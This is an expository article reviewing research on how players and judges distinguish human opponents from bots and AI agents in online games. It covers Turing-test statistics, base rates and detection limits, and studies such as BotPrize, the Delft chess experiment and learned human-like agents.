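# Telling human players from AI in online games

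## What it takes to tell a person from a bot in a game

A bot is software that takes a player's place in a game. It may be anything from a short script that clicks the same spot all night to an AI system that has learned from millions of matches. Bots can play almost any online game, though people who play online assume, often correctly, that they are playing with other people. They rarely see who is playing. They see a character with a name over its head, or pieces moving on a board, and these look much the same whether a person or a bot controls them.

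Players can try to tell whether an opponent is a person or a bot by watching how it plays and sometimes by talking to it. The company that runs the game can also use its play logs, the server's record of what each account did and when. Skill with one kind of evidence is a poor predictor of skill with another, so it helps to treat them separately.

### Who runs bots, and why

Every large game has software-controlled characters that nobody mistakes for people, such as shopkeepers, guards and monsters. Developers call these non-player characters. *Game AI Not Fun?* (2026), a review of research on how much people enjoy human and computer opponents, groups them with computer-controlled opponents and teammates. Only the opponents and teammates are confused with human players, because a person could have been playing in their place.

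The simplest bot is a script, a fixed list of instructions: walk to the rock, mine it, carry the ore back, start again. Scripts suit massively multiplayer online games (MMOs), which are persistent worlds shared by thousands of players at once, because these games reward long hours of repetitive work. A player-run bot is any bot that an account holder uses against the game's rules, whatever the technique behind it. Its owner usually wants to gather goods or win matches. Some owners sell the in-game goods or money they gather for real money, which players call gold farming. All these owners have good reason to hide what they are doing.

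A company bot is one that the game's operator puts into matches, with or without telling players. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) gives several reasons for building bots that pass for people. They can fill a new multiplayer game, which is dull until enough people have joined. They can also serve as opponents, teachers or partners, and they let developers test a game by simulating the people who will play it. The operator knows which accounts are its own bots, so only the players can mistake them for people.

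A learned agent gets its skill from training, either on records of human games or by playing against copies of itself. Both cheaters and companies can use one. The best-known example is AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in 2016, though it never pretended to be a person. Plaat (2020) recalls in *Learning to Play* that a few of its moves surprised the commentators. Training on human games produces more ordinary play, but Świechowski and Ślęzak point out that an agent that learns from the whole population will probably play like an average of its players, which may not resemble any particular person.

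Some bots also talk. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can hold a written conversation, can join games that consist mostly of talking. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) put language models into a live social deduction game, where players must work out who among them is hiding something, and studied how middle-school pupils spotted the models. Chatting bots are much older than language models, though. In the early 1990s, Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University wrote Julia, a bot for TinyMUDs, which were shared worlds made entirely of text. Foner's essay *What's an Agent, Anyway?* describes how Julia connected to the game exactly as a human player would, so nothing in the connection marked it as a program.

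### What another player can observe

In most games, the main evidence is the player's moves and their timing. Świechowski and Ślęzak, who also trained software to tell people from bots in a tactical game, collected the signs that researchers have reported. These include pixel-perfect aim and reactions with no visible delay. Many of the reports concern *Unreal Tournament 2004*, a shooter that researchers have long used to test human likeness. Bots in that game picked up items without looking at them, got stuck on walls and ledges, and kept repeating mistakes that a person would have learned from.

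People also waste time. They stop to admire a building or, in one of the *Diablo* games, draw shapes with the trail of ice their character leaves behind. A program written to win has no reason to do this. It also lacks the usual human scruples. In Świechowski and Ślęzak's tactical game, a bot won a match by shooting through its own soldier to kill the last enemy, a move human players seldom make.

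Developers can remove the obvious signs by slowing a bot's reactions and making its aim less accurate, but the bot then often plays so badly that it still looks artificial. The judge's viewpoint also matters. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite a study in which people judged bots more accurately when they watched from a camera behind the character than when they saw through its eyes. An ordinary player in the middle of a fight has neither view and sees the other character only in glimpses.

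Names are weak evidence, since anyone can invent one, and a jumble of letters may come from a person typing in a hurry. Chat can be strong evidence if the other player answers, but silence is very weak evidence because many people never chat with strangers. Some AI systems now converse aloud, which weakens the advantage voice once seemed to have over text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) describes an online game in which people listen to a recorded dialogue and decide whether one of the speakers is a machine.

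### The Turing test and its measures

Most experiments on this question descend from a proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing. In 1950 he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges written messages with unseen partners and must say which is the machine. Two years earlier he had sketched a narrower version in which the partners only play chess, so the evidence in a Turing test can be game moves as well as conversation. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) defines the test precisely. The partner is the real agent half the time and an imitator the other half, and the imitator passes if the judge is right with probability no higher than 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small margin above chance.

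Judges asked to identify bots know that machines are present, but players in an ordinary match usually don't think about it. An unsuspecting test recreates the players' situation by not telling people beforehand that some partners may be machines. *CHATTERBOTS, TINYMUDS, and the Turing Test* (Mauldin, 1994) describes Julia, a chatbot that met TinyMUD players under these conditions, and also discusses the Loebner Prize, a contest whose judges try to identify programs. Testing warned judges measures how well people can detect machines when they try, while an unsuspecting test measures how often people suspect a machine without being warned.

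A judge's hit rate is the share of bots correctly called bots, and the false alarm rate is the share of humans wrongly called bots. A single accuracy figure combines the two and can hide a bias toward one answer. If one opponent in ten is a bot, a player who calls everyone human is right 90% of the time but catches no bots. A player who calls everyone a bot is also right 90% of the time when nine opponents in ten are bots.

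The same weakness affects the success rate, the main measure in *Human or Machine?*, which is the share of trials in which listeners take a system for human. The study treats a value above 50% as a sign that people cannot tell the difference, but that value means little without the rate at which the same listeners accept real people as human. If a machine scores 55%, listeners who accept real people 90% of the time can tell the two apart quite well, while listeners who accept real people 55% of the time cannot tell them apart at all.

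Good designs therefore include cases with no bot. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) screened 14 chess players before asking them to judge AI play. Each candidate reviewed 20 recorded game segments, ten with a bot on one side and ten with people on both. They had to name the bot's side or, in the human-only segments, could answer "Neither". Somebody who always sees a bot cannot score above 50%. Twelve candidates reached the pass mark of 70%, with a median of 75%. However, as the paper describes the procedure, "Neither" was offered only where it was the right answer. A candidate who noticed this could get all ten human-only segments right, guess on the rest, and score 75% on average, the same as the median.

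### Why most accusations can be wrong

Hit rate and false alarm rate describe a judge's verdicts when the truth is already known. A player who has just decided that an opponent was a bot instead needs to know how likely that verdict is to be right. This depends on the base rate, the share of all players in the game who are bots.

The share of accusations that are correct depends on how common bots are, as well as on the judge's skill. In an experiment in which people judged by talking, they caught 60% of bots and wrongly flagged 27% of humans. If a judge with those rates met 1,000 opponents, 100 of them bots, the judge would catch 60 bots and flag 243 of the 900 humans, so 60 of 303 accusations, or about 20%, would be right. If 500 of the opponents were bots, the same judge would catch 300 bots and flag 135 humans, so 300 of 435 accusations, or about 69%, would be right.

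The following table compares this judge with two invented ones that have the same accuracy when half of the opponents are bots.

| Judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy at even odds | Accusations that are right, half are bots | Accusations that are right, one in ten is a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 33% | 0% | 66.5% | 100% | 100% |
| In between | 60% | 27% | 66.5% | 69% | 20% |
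| Suspicious | 93% | 60% | 66.5% | 61% | 15% |

The three judges would look equally good in an experiment that had even odds of a human or a bot and reported only accuracy. In a real game they would behave very differently, and most players would rather be matched with the one who is reluctant to accuse. If one opponent in ten is a bot, a judge with a 60% hit rate needs a false alarm rate below about 7% for more than half of their accusations to be right.

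If one opponent in ten is a bot, the judge who catches 60% of the bots labels 697 of the 1,000 opponents as human, and 657 of those are human. A "human" verdict is therefore correct 94% of the time, compared with 90% for assuming that every opponent is human.

The same arithmetic applies to detection software. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If only 1% of essays come from AI, about 16% of the essays it flags are AI-written.

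### The best any judge could do

Some of a judge's errors come from inattention or bad habits. Others are unavoidable, because people and bots sometimes do the same thing. Statisticians measure the difference between two sources of behaviour by their total variation distance, TV. Write P(x) for the probability that a human shows behaviour x, and Q(x) for the probability that a bot does. Then

TV = ½ × the sum over all x of |P(x) − Q(x)|.

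It is 0 if humans and bots behave identically and 1 if they never do the same thing. At even odds the best policy is to name whichever source shows the observed behaviour more often. That policy fails only when the less likely source was at work, and adding up those cases gives an error of ½ × (1 − TV). The best possible accuracy is therefore

½ + TV/2.

Schnell expresses the formula as an error, and Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, expresses it as an accuracy. Both write about essays, but the derivation does not depend on the behaviour being text.

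Suppose a player is equally likely to be a human or a bot, 30% of humans idle at some point in a match, 5% of bots do, and the judge sees nothing else. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.25, so the judge's accuracy can be at most 62.5%. The judge reaches this accuracy by calling every player who idles human and everyone else a bot. This policy has a hit rate of 95%, but its false alarm rate is 70%, so it wrongly labels most humans as bots.

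A judge's results also give a minimum value for the TV. Garland shows that any judge's hit rate minus their false alarm rate cannot exceed the TV. The judge with a 60% hit rate and a 27% false alarm rate has a gap of 33 points, so the TV between people and bots in that setting must have been at least 0.33. It may have been higher, and a better judge might have achieved a larger gap. Certainty requires a TV of 1, which would mean that no human ever does what a bot does.

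TV depends on what the judge observes, and a judge can sometimes get a more informative observation. Schnell contrasts a detector reading a finished essay with Turing's judge, who chooses the next question based on the last answer. Being able to choose questions never makes the best possible test worse, and may make it much better. Like the detector, the language model that served as an extra judge in *Detecting AI Impostors* couldn't ask questions; it received the transcript after the match. A player still in the match can step into the other player's path, drop something valuable, or type a strange remark, and then watch the response.

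Whether more turns help depends on the judge's skill. Mitropolsky and colleagues tested whether language models could tell copies of themselves from other models imitating them. When Gemini 3.1 Pro posed as Claude, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 40% of the time after one turn, no better than chance, and 90% of the time with three or more turns. A much smaller model, Ministral 8B, kept mistaking Gemini's imitation for a copy of itself, however many turns it had.

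### How evidence adds up over moves

A single move is rarely enough to tell a bot from a human, but a match contains many moves. The likelihood ratio for a move is the probability that a bot would make it divided by the probability that a human would. Multiplying the judge's starting odds that the player is a bot by the ratio for every move gives the final odds. Statisticians add the logarithms of the ratios instead, because adding is easier than multiplying. The total is also the ideal score. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) proves that no detector can beat one that uses the likelihood ratio.

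Suppose the opponent is a bot and each move adds 0.05 to the total on average. One such move raises the odds that the opponent is a bot by about 5%, far too little to notice. To be 99% sure, a judge needs odds of 99 to 1. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so a judge who starts at even odds needs about 4.6/0.05 = 92 moves, more than two chess games of forty moves a side. If only one opponent in ten is a bot, the judge starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs about 136 moves.

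These are averages, and a run of untypical moves can delay the verdict or produce a false one. The sum also has to allow for the dependence between a player's moves. Ten identical clicks in a row count as fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence if the first made the other nine likely. The number of observations needed grows as 1/δ² for a difference of δ in total variation, so a bot that differs half as much from human players takes four times as long to catch.

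A player who reconsiders after every match whether an opponent is a bot, and stops at the first suspicious one, will eventually accuse somebody innocent. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) addresses this problem with a test that works like a bet. The watcher starts with a stake of 1 and in each round multiplies it by a factor that rises when play departs from what a starting assumption predicts. The factors are set so that, if the assumption is true, the stake cannot grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however long the watching goes on. The paper tests the assumption that the players keep to an equilibrium, a pattern from which nobody gains by departing alone. The same method could test the assumption that a player is human, if somebody could first specify how humans play.

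### Few actions, many kinds of people

Rock-paper-scissors is close to the hardest game in which to tell a person from a bot. Each throw is one of three, none better than the others, and the game-theoretic strategy is to choose at random. Software does this perfectly, and people come close. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 360 students play 300 rounds each in groups of six. On average, the students threw rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%.

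Against a bot that throws at random, those averages give a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.02 for a single throw, so the ideal judge is right about 51% of the time. The log-likelihood ratio averages roughly 0.00125 per throw. The judge would therefore need more than 3,600 throws, twelve times the length of the experiment, to go from even odds to 99% confidence. A programmer could remove even this small difference by having the bot throw rock 36% of the time.

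The order of the throws is more informative than the totals. The students tended to repeat their last throw, especially after a win, and in most versions of the game they tended to switch after a loss. Such habits can leave the totals even, so a judge who looked only at totals would miss them. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger difference, from a comparison of 411 people and four language models in 300-round games against simple programs with exploitable patterns. The stronger models, including GPT 5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognized the patterns much sooner than people did. The computer model that best described the people tracked only how often the opponent made each throw, while the one for Gemini also tracked which throw followed which. A judge might play an obvious pattern and see how quickly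 the other player recognizes it, although the study did not try this.

A judge has far more evidence in an open-world game, where a player can go anywhere, help or rob a stranger, collect useless items, or get lost. To imitate the rock-paper-scissors players, a bot has to match three numbers, or a few dozen if it copies their habits from throw to throw. Nobody can write an equivalent list for a city full of people. Świechowski and Ślęzak propose, as an open hypothesis, that the harder it is to build a human-like bot for a game, the easier it is to tell bots from people in it. *Ms. Pac-Man* fits this hypothesis, since it is a fairly simple game and researchers had trouble telling the two apart. Garland reports the same pattern in student writing, where it is harder to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a 500-word summary of a set article than a personal reflection. The difficulty of building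 a human-like bot can change, though. A bot that learns from enough human play could become hard to tell from a person in a complex game too.

Rich games also make the differences between human players more visible. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite work on *Unreal Tournament 2004* in which skill separated playing styles more than any other factor, and weak players matched with experts were statistical outliers. Playing differently from other humans is therefore weak evidence that a player is a bot.

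People's play varies even in rock-paper-scissors. Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025) found in *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* that each person has a characteristic set of habits and switches between them every few rounds, while each throw's average across all players stays near one third. In Wang, Xu and Zhou's study, a player one standard deviation above the mean threw rock about 44% of the time. If a judge knew that in advance, and the other two throws were equally common, about 190 throws would be enough to tell the player from a bot, instead of 3,600. But a judge facing a stranger does not know which throw that player favours.

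Some people play like scripts. Arai and colleagues recruited 1,370 volunteers and kept 298 who finished the game and seemed to be paying attention. They excluded players who took less than 0.6 seconds a round or gave the same response more than 15 times in a row. Excluding such people makes sense in an experiment, but they remain in the population of a real game, where bot hunters will mistake them for bots.

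In Garland's example, one human in ten behaves almost exactly like the bot, within a TV of 0.05. A test that catches 80% of bots from a single observation must then wrongly flag at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%, of all humans, which is 750 people in a population of 10,000. If no individual may face a false alarm rate above 1%, and the most bot-like human is at that same distance of 0.05, the test can catch at most 6% of the bots. The figures are illustrative and Garland was writing about students, but the inequality also holds for players, and no improvement in the detector removes it. More evidence about the same person does help, such as several pieces of work from one student or weeks of play from one game account.

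## Experiments where people judge play alone

When Turing sketched the chess version of his test in 1948, he wanted the human contestant to be "a rather poor" player. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) argues that this choice made the person and the machine more alike. Weak players find their moves largely by searching possibilities, as a chess program does, while strong players more often recognize a familiar position. Turing reported that the two contestants were hard to tell apart, perhaps partly because the person was playing like a machine. Few later experiments have matched their contestants' skill so deliberately, which makes some of their results hard to interpret.

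### The BotPrize

The BotPrize was a contest for bots that could pass as people in *Unreal Tournament 2004*. It ran every year from 2008 to 2012 and again in 2014. In *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, Hingston (2009) proposed the format, analysed the first contest, and concluded that the test was challenging but that existing techniques showed promise. In the early years, each judge played ten-minute rounds against a person and a bot and rated both on a scale. To pass, a bot needed the top mark from four of the five judges.

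In 2010 the organizers moved the judging into the game, as Even, Bosser and Buche recount in *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* (2021). Every player, including the bots, carried a judging gun that tagged an opponent as human or bot. A correct tag killed the opponent, and a wrong one killed the judge's character. A later rule dropped the penalty and let judges change a tag until the match ended, so they did not learn immediately whether they were right.

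UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, was one of two bots that won the grand prize in 2012. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen describe it in *BotPrize 2012 Champion* as a list of behaviours in order of priority: get unstuck, pick up a good weapon, judge, fight, chase, explore. The team developed the fighting behaviour with neuroevolution, which breeds neural networks over many generations and keeps those that do best. The networks had to deal damage, avoid damage and avoid bumping into walls. To rule out inhuman aim, the team made the bot's shots less accurate when it moved fast or fired from far away. When it got stuck or had nothing to do, the bot replayed movements recorded from people. It also fired the judging gun so that it appeared to be judging too.

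In *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary*, Schrum told UT Austin News that people with a grudge will chase an enemy even when it does them no good, and that the bot could mimic this. According to UTCS, the university's computer science department, the team found that a network evolved only to fight well also moved much as people do, so it did not need a second goal of resembling human recordings.

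The other winner was MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu. It copied the behaviour of the player in front of it, and the paper *MirrorBot* gives this as a reason for the bot's success.

MirrorBot's humanness rating, the share of its tags that marked it as human, was 52.2%. UT^2 scored 51.9%, the next bot 36.0% and the last 16.0%. The human players averaged 40%, and New Atlas reports that only two of the four scored above 50%.

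These percentages rest on very few verdicts. Schrum and colleagues report 27 for UT^2 and 23 for MirrorBot, so 14 and 12 of them were "human". Either bot would have fallen below 50% and missed the prize if one of its "human" verdicts had gone the other way. Miikkulainen said the result was "not a fluke", and UT^2 had won a warm-up contest shortly before, but with 27 verdicts its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 69%.

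The human players' low score is more informative. Gizmodo objected that real people should have scored 100%, and that the judges had therefore failed. The scores support that criticism. The six bots averaged 34%, so the judges called bots "bot" about 66% of the time, only slightly more often than they called people "bot" (about 60%). They did worse than chance against the two winning bots, which they called "bot" only 48% of the time, less often than they did the people.

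The contest probably caused some of this. Even and colleagues argue that the judging gun distorted the game, because people who follow an opponent around to decide what it is, or act strangely to see how it reacts, don't play as they would in an ordinary match. The human players therefore gave the judges a poor example of human play, while a bot that copied its opponent was well suited to the situation. The 2012 result is a milestone in the history of hand-built bots, but it is weak evidence of how well players detect bots in a normal game.

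### Judging without spoiling the game

Even and colleagues tried three ways to avoid this problem, all in the same shooter. They first hid the purpose of the test. They told sixteen engineering students only that the experiment was about video games, and asked about the opponent in a questionnaire that also covered the music, the map and the length of the match. Eleven guessed the purpose anyway, and five said they had changed how they played.

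For the next experiment they gave up on secrecy and ran a contest at a French conference on AI. Sixty attendees each played four short matches, three against bots and one against another attendee, and gave a verdict after each match instead of using a judging gun. The humanness score rose with each "human" verdict and fell with each "bot" verdict. People averaged 0.38, while the bots ranged from −0.19 to −0.33. If each verdict counted as plus or minus one, the judges took people for human about 69% of the time and the best bot for human about 40%. They were far more accurate than the BotPrize judges, although the bots were different.

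Ten of the sixty judges were right about all four opponents, and ten were wrong about at least three. Even and colleagues found that the best judges tended to play shooting and fighting games and were used to many kinds of opponent, including bots and strangers. The worst mostly played games without combat. Some newcomers were startled when an opponent jumped when spotted, although shooter players often do this to avoid being shot in the head.

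This makes sense, but four matches are too few to separate good judges from lucky ones. The scores imply an average accuracy of about 65%. If each of the sixty judges had a 65% chance of being right in every match, about eleven would have got all four right and about eight would have got at least three wrong. Experience may well matter, because the link with the kind of game people played was statistically significant, although the link with how often they played was not.

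In the third experiment, players did not have to judge whether their opponents were bots. Even and colleagues added a form for reporting cheats to the shooter, like those in many online games, with "using bots" as an option. They told seventeen players that they were studying such forms and that somebody might be cheating, which was untrue. Ten of the players faced two bots and one other person at a time, and the other seven faced only people. Players who faced bots filed an average of 2.7 reports, compared with 1 for the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. About 85% of the reports in the mixed matches were against bots.

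Players reported bots five times as often as they reported humans, according to Even and colleagues. But each player in the mixed matches faced twice as many bots as people, so a single bot drew about three times as many reports as a single human. The difference is still clear, and nobody had asked these players to look for bots.

But the players did not conclude that they had met bots. When Even and colleagues asked them afterwards how many of their three opponents had been bots, players who had faced two guessed 0.6 on average, and players who had faced none guessed 0.7. In their reports, some had ticked "using bots", but many had complained of automatic aiming or an unnatural resistance to damage. The number of reports seems to measure how odd or unfair an opponent appears, which a player can notice without suspecting a bot.

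The reports also reversed the order of the conference contest. A Human Guy, the bot that had won it, drew twice as many reports as AOP, which had come last. With ten players this could be chance, but Even and colleagues were not surprised, because A Human Guy also works by mirroring. A judge who sees an opponent copy their movements may think another judge is trying to communicate, while someone who only wants to win sees a player behaving strangely. If that explanation is right, a bot can do well in a contest because the judges know they are in one, and still stand out in ordinary play.

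### Experienced and inexperienced judges

In *Immersion level and bot player identification in a multiplayer online game*, Łupkowski and Krajewska (2018) tested more directly whether experience helps people recognize bots. They recruited 30 people who had never played *World of Warships*, an online game in which two teams of ships fight each other. Half played games at least a few times a week, and the other half played rarely or never. After a training session, each person fought for about ten minutes alongside human teammates, against a team of either all humans or all bots. They then answered a questionnaire about which kind of team they had faced.

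Eleven of the 15 experienced players answered correctly. Of the 15 inexperienced players, eight answered correctly according to the paper's table, but its description of the individual errors implies seven. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant with either count, and in groups this small only a very large difference would have been significant.

The experienced players recognized all seven human teams but only four of the eight bot teams. Like the people who met Julia in TinyMUD, they assumed that others were human unless they noticed signs of a bot. According to the description of the errors, the inexperienced players took five of eight human teams for bots and three of seven bot teams for humans, which is no better than guessing.

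Łupkowski and Krajewska had also expected players who were more absorbed in the game to judge worse, but the results did not confirm this. Most players in both groups said they had concentrated on steering and shooting, which left little attention for the enemy's behaviour. People new to this warship game are probably worse judges than its regular players would be, so the experiment may underestimate how much experience helps.

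### The Delft chess experiment

Chess allows a more controlled test, because researchers can reduce everything a player sees of the opponent to a sequence of moves. Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, had 24 players play eight games each at Delft University of Technology. Each player met four kinds of opponent twice, in an order that the experimenters balanced across players:

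- a human amateur, the same man throughout, with a rating of about 1136 on the scale of the chess site Lichess
- Maia, a neural network trained on 12 million human games to predict the moves of players rated around 1100
- Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, set to level 4 of 20
- Stockfish 16 at full strength, far beyond any human

The players had an average rating of 1564. They always played White and started at move ten, from roughly equal positions that were new to both them and the human opponent. Each side had five minutes for the game. The experimenter entered every reply after about ten seconds, whether it came from a human or a program, because an instant reply in a hard position would reveal that the opponent was a program. Eisma and colleagues told the players that their task was to identify the opponent and that the mix of humans and programs might vary. The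 players thought aloud during each game and gave a verdict at the end.

| Opponent | Games | Verdict "human" | Verdict "engine" | Share "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human amateur | 48 | 34 | 14 | 71% |
| Maia | 48 | 33 | 15 | 69% |
| Weakened Stockfish | 48 | 18 | 30 | 38% |
| Full Stockfish | 48 | 12 | 36 | 25% |

The players mistook the human for a program in 14 of 48 games, a false alarm rate of 29%. They correctly identified full Stockfish as a program 75% of the time, weakened Stockfish 63% of the time and Maia 31% of the time. Maia's hit rate was only two points above the false alarm rate, so the players' verdicts were almost useless for telling Maia from the human. The sample is too small to prove that the two were indistinguishable, since the true gap could be as large as 20 points, but the gap was clearly smaller for Maia than for either version of Stockfish.

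The players were right in 60% of the 192 games, but would have been right in 75% if they had called every opponent a program. They said "human" in 97 games and "engine" in 95, as if they expected an even mix. Online players have the same difficulty because they aren't told how many of their opponents are bots.

Stronger players were somewhat better at identifying full Stockfish as a program and somewhat worse at identifying Maia as one. The correlation between a player's rating and calling Maia human was 0.38, just short of statistical significance with 24 people. Eisma and colleagues suggest that strong players are better at recognizing human-like moves but did not realize that a program could make them.

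Eisma and colleagues acknowledge a simpler possible explanation, that players judged by whether they won rather than by the style of the moves. The human and Maia were both much weaker than the average player in the study, and the players mostly beat them. Weakened Stockfish was slightly stronger than the average player, and full Stockfish won almost every time. Players who assumed that any opponent they beat was human would have produced much the same results. The experiment would have separated style from strength if all the opponents had been about as good as the players.

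Some details suggest that players did not judge by strength alone. They used words such as "strange", "weird" and "illogical" more often against weakened Stockfish than against any other opponent, including full-strength Stockfish, so they were reacting to the kind of move as well as to the result. Stronger players also rated both Maia and the human as weak opponents. If weakness alone had made an opponent seem human, stronger players should have been more likely to call the real human "human" too, but they were not (the correlation was −0.12). However, correlations from 24 people are unreliable, and repeating the experiment with opponents of equal strength would be a much better test.

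### Bots that learn from people

To play at a lower level, Stockfish occasionally chooses a worse move than it could, so it mixes brilliant moves with senseless ones. Maia makes the mistakes that people of a certain strength make, because it learned from their games. This difference also showed up outside the laboratory, in a faster game whose players were not being tested on chess programs.

In *Bot or not?*, Smeddinck (2020) studied what happens when a player drops out of an online match. Many games replace the player with a bot, which the remaining players often find unsatisfactory. Smeddinck and collaborators at the University of Bremen released a fighting game, *Korona:Nemesis*, on Steam and ran a four-week field study with 312 participants. The game simulated the loss of a human player and replaced them with either a conventional rule-based bot or a neural network trained to model players'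 behaviour.

Smeddinck reports that players noticed the rule-based substitutes but could not tell the learned ones from the original human players. Players who suspected a learned substitute saw no more change in its performance or predictability than those who thought all their opponents had been human. This suggests that even correct suspicions were often lucky guesses.

Unlike chess players in a laboratory, the people in this study were playing a real game on their own computers. The study also favours the bot in one respect, because a substitute takes over a character that a person has been controlling. The other players have already seen that character behave like a human, and they have only the rest of the match to change their minds. A learned bot that played whole matches, one after another, would give them much more evidence.

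### Trained agents in 2025 and 2026

Game-playing agents usually learn by trial and error, earning a reward when they succeed, whether or not they play as a person would. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, tried to correct this. Their method cuts recordings of people into short sequences of up to nine movements, groups similar sequences together, and lets the agent choose only among the results. The agent still learns which sequence earns the most reward, but all its options are human-like. In the tasks, a simulated robot hand opened a door, hammered a nail, twirled a pen and moved a ball, so the method was not tested in a game.

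Nineteen people compared pairs of videos and chose the more human-like one. Across all comparisons, human recordings won 74% of the time and the best new agent won 71%. Agents that used the same learning methods without the human movements won between 14% and 38%. Guo and colleagues conclude that the best agent performs comparably to a person.

A more direct test in the same study supports a weaker conclusion. Evaluators had to pick the human from pairs of one human and one agent. They chose the best agent 39% of the time and the human 61% of the time. The two results are compatible because the 71% and 74% figures both include many easy wins over clumsy agents, which don't measure how the two leaders compare with each other. Any "human-likeness ranking" that pools comparisons this way will make the top entries look closer than they are.

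The videos also show that success at the task had little to do with looking human. One conventional agent opened the door in 96% of attempts, but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand while pulling, and one evaluator complained that its wrist made "a weird gesture". Another opened the door in 43% of attempts and hardly ever passed for human.

Chess players took a similar test in 2026. *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* introduces LLAMIA, a language model that works with a chess engine. LLAMIA receives the engine's internal representation of the board directly, while a comparison version receives only a written summary of the engine's evaluations. Training rewarded both versions partly for predicting people's moves. The twelve players who passed the screening described earlier, all rated at least 1700, watched short replays and said which side was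 the AI.

The players picked out the comparison version in 72% of trials and LLAMIA in 39%. Guessing between two sides gives 50%, so the paper describes detection of LLAMIA as below chance. That probably reads too much into the result. Each player judged ten replays, for 120 verdicts in all, covering LLAMIA, the comparison version and human play. If the three had equal shares, about 40 verdicts concerned LLAMIA, and 39% of 40 is compatible with guessing. The players were also right in 83% of the replays that contained no AI, but the paper again describes "Neither" as an option only where it was the correct answer.

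Each replay showed the players only ten half-moves, five per side, at a fixed three seconds per half-move, and left out the opening. That is too little for small statistical differences to add up, so the result shows only that LLAMIA passes a brief inspection, not whether it could pass one lasting a whole game, or twenty games against the same person.

The players also rated how human their opponent had seemed. 72% agreed that Maia played like a person, compared with 65% for LLAMIA and 42% for the comparison version. These ratings are best taken as general impressions, because the wording "My opponent played like a human player" is odd for a task in which people watched replays.

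### The cues judges name, and which ones work

Before their first game, the Delft players said they would recognize a program by its very precise tactics, unusual mistakes, needless sacrifices and strange use of time. Judges in the other experiments gave similar answers. None of the studies checked how accurate every cue was, but comparing the judges' reasons with their verdicts gives a fair idea of how well the cues worked.

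**Precision** is a good sign of a bot that nobody has tried to disguise. In the 2026 chess study, it was the main reason players gave for identifying full Stockfish, the comparison version. Players usually caught this version, and 65% of the comments on it concerned its style, for instance that it "never played a dubious move". But designers can remove precision, as the Texas team did, and it can also make skilled people look like bots. Even the strongest program in the chess study passed for human in a quarter of its games, so some players either missed its precision or attributed it to a good opponent.

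**Mistakes** are much less reliable, because judges disagree about what they mean. The Delft players cited blunders both as signs of a human, because a program would surely avoid them, and as signs of an engine, because only a program would make them. They reasoned both ways about the real human, whose simple errors persuaded some players that they were facing a program on a low setting. The kind of mistake did help. Moves that seemed to have no purpose were typical of weakened Stockfish, while players accepted Maia's errors as ordinary carelessness or short-sightedness.

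People disagree in the same way when they judge the game itself. Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) asked players whether a person or an AI had designed a game level. One player saw an enemy right beside the starting point, decided that somebody had built the level to annoy people, and judged it human-made. Another played a level that killed anyone who did not move at once, and wrote that no human would design a game that way.

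Judges also disagree about what **disorder** indicates. Experienced players in the warship test said that human teams are "chaotic", so a team with a sophisticated plan was probably made up of bots. This fits a game where strangers play together without time to agree on anything. Other participants took chaos as evidence of bots. The experienced group recognized every human team, so their view may have some value. But they also mistook half of the bot teams for humans, so those teams must have seemed chaotic enough. Purposeless behaviour by a single player, such as wandering off or holding a grudge, is also an unreliable sign of a human, because designers now program it into bots.

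**Repetition** looks like a more promising sign of a bot than the judges' comments suggest. While preparing their conference contest, Even and colleagues noticed that some bots became predictable after about three minutes, going back and forth, taking the same path or attacking in the same way each time. The team therefore allowed matches to last longer than that. A judge who sees only a short clip has no chance to notice such habits, and a player who meets an opponent once may not either.

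These experiments provide less evidence about **timing** than about any other cue. The Delft players expected programs to answer difficult moves too quickly, but the experimenter waited ten seconds every time, and all the clips in the 2026 study played at one speed. Online players can see how long an opponent takes, so they might catch some programs more often than the Delft players did.

Judges' confidence is also a poor guide to their accuracy. The Delft players were about as confident in their verdicts on Maia as on the other opponents, although they were wrong about Maia more than two-thirds of the time. In the warship test, the experienced players were more confident than the less experienced ones and were often surprised to learn that they had been wrong. Only the 2026 chess players showed some awareness of their limits. They rated their confidence at 2.6 out of 5 for LLAMIA and 3.4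 for the comparison version, and in 38% of their comments on LLAMIA they could not name a reason for their choice.

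## Experiments where people judge by talking

A judge who can talk to the other player can test them with questions. In 2023, a free online game called Human or Not paired each player with a stranger or a bot for two minutes of chat, and players then guessed whether they had talked to a person or a bot. In the first month, more than 1.5 million people had over ten million conversations, according to *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026). Players recognized 73% of the people and 60% of the bots, the same rates as the judge in the earlier example of false accusations.

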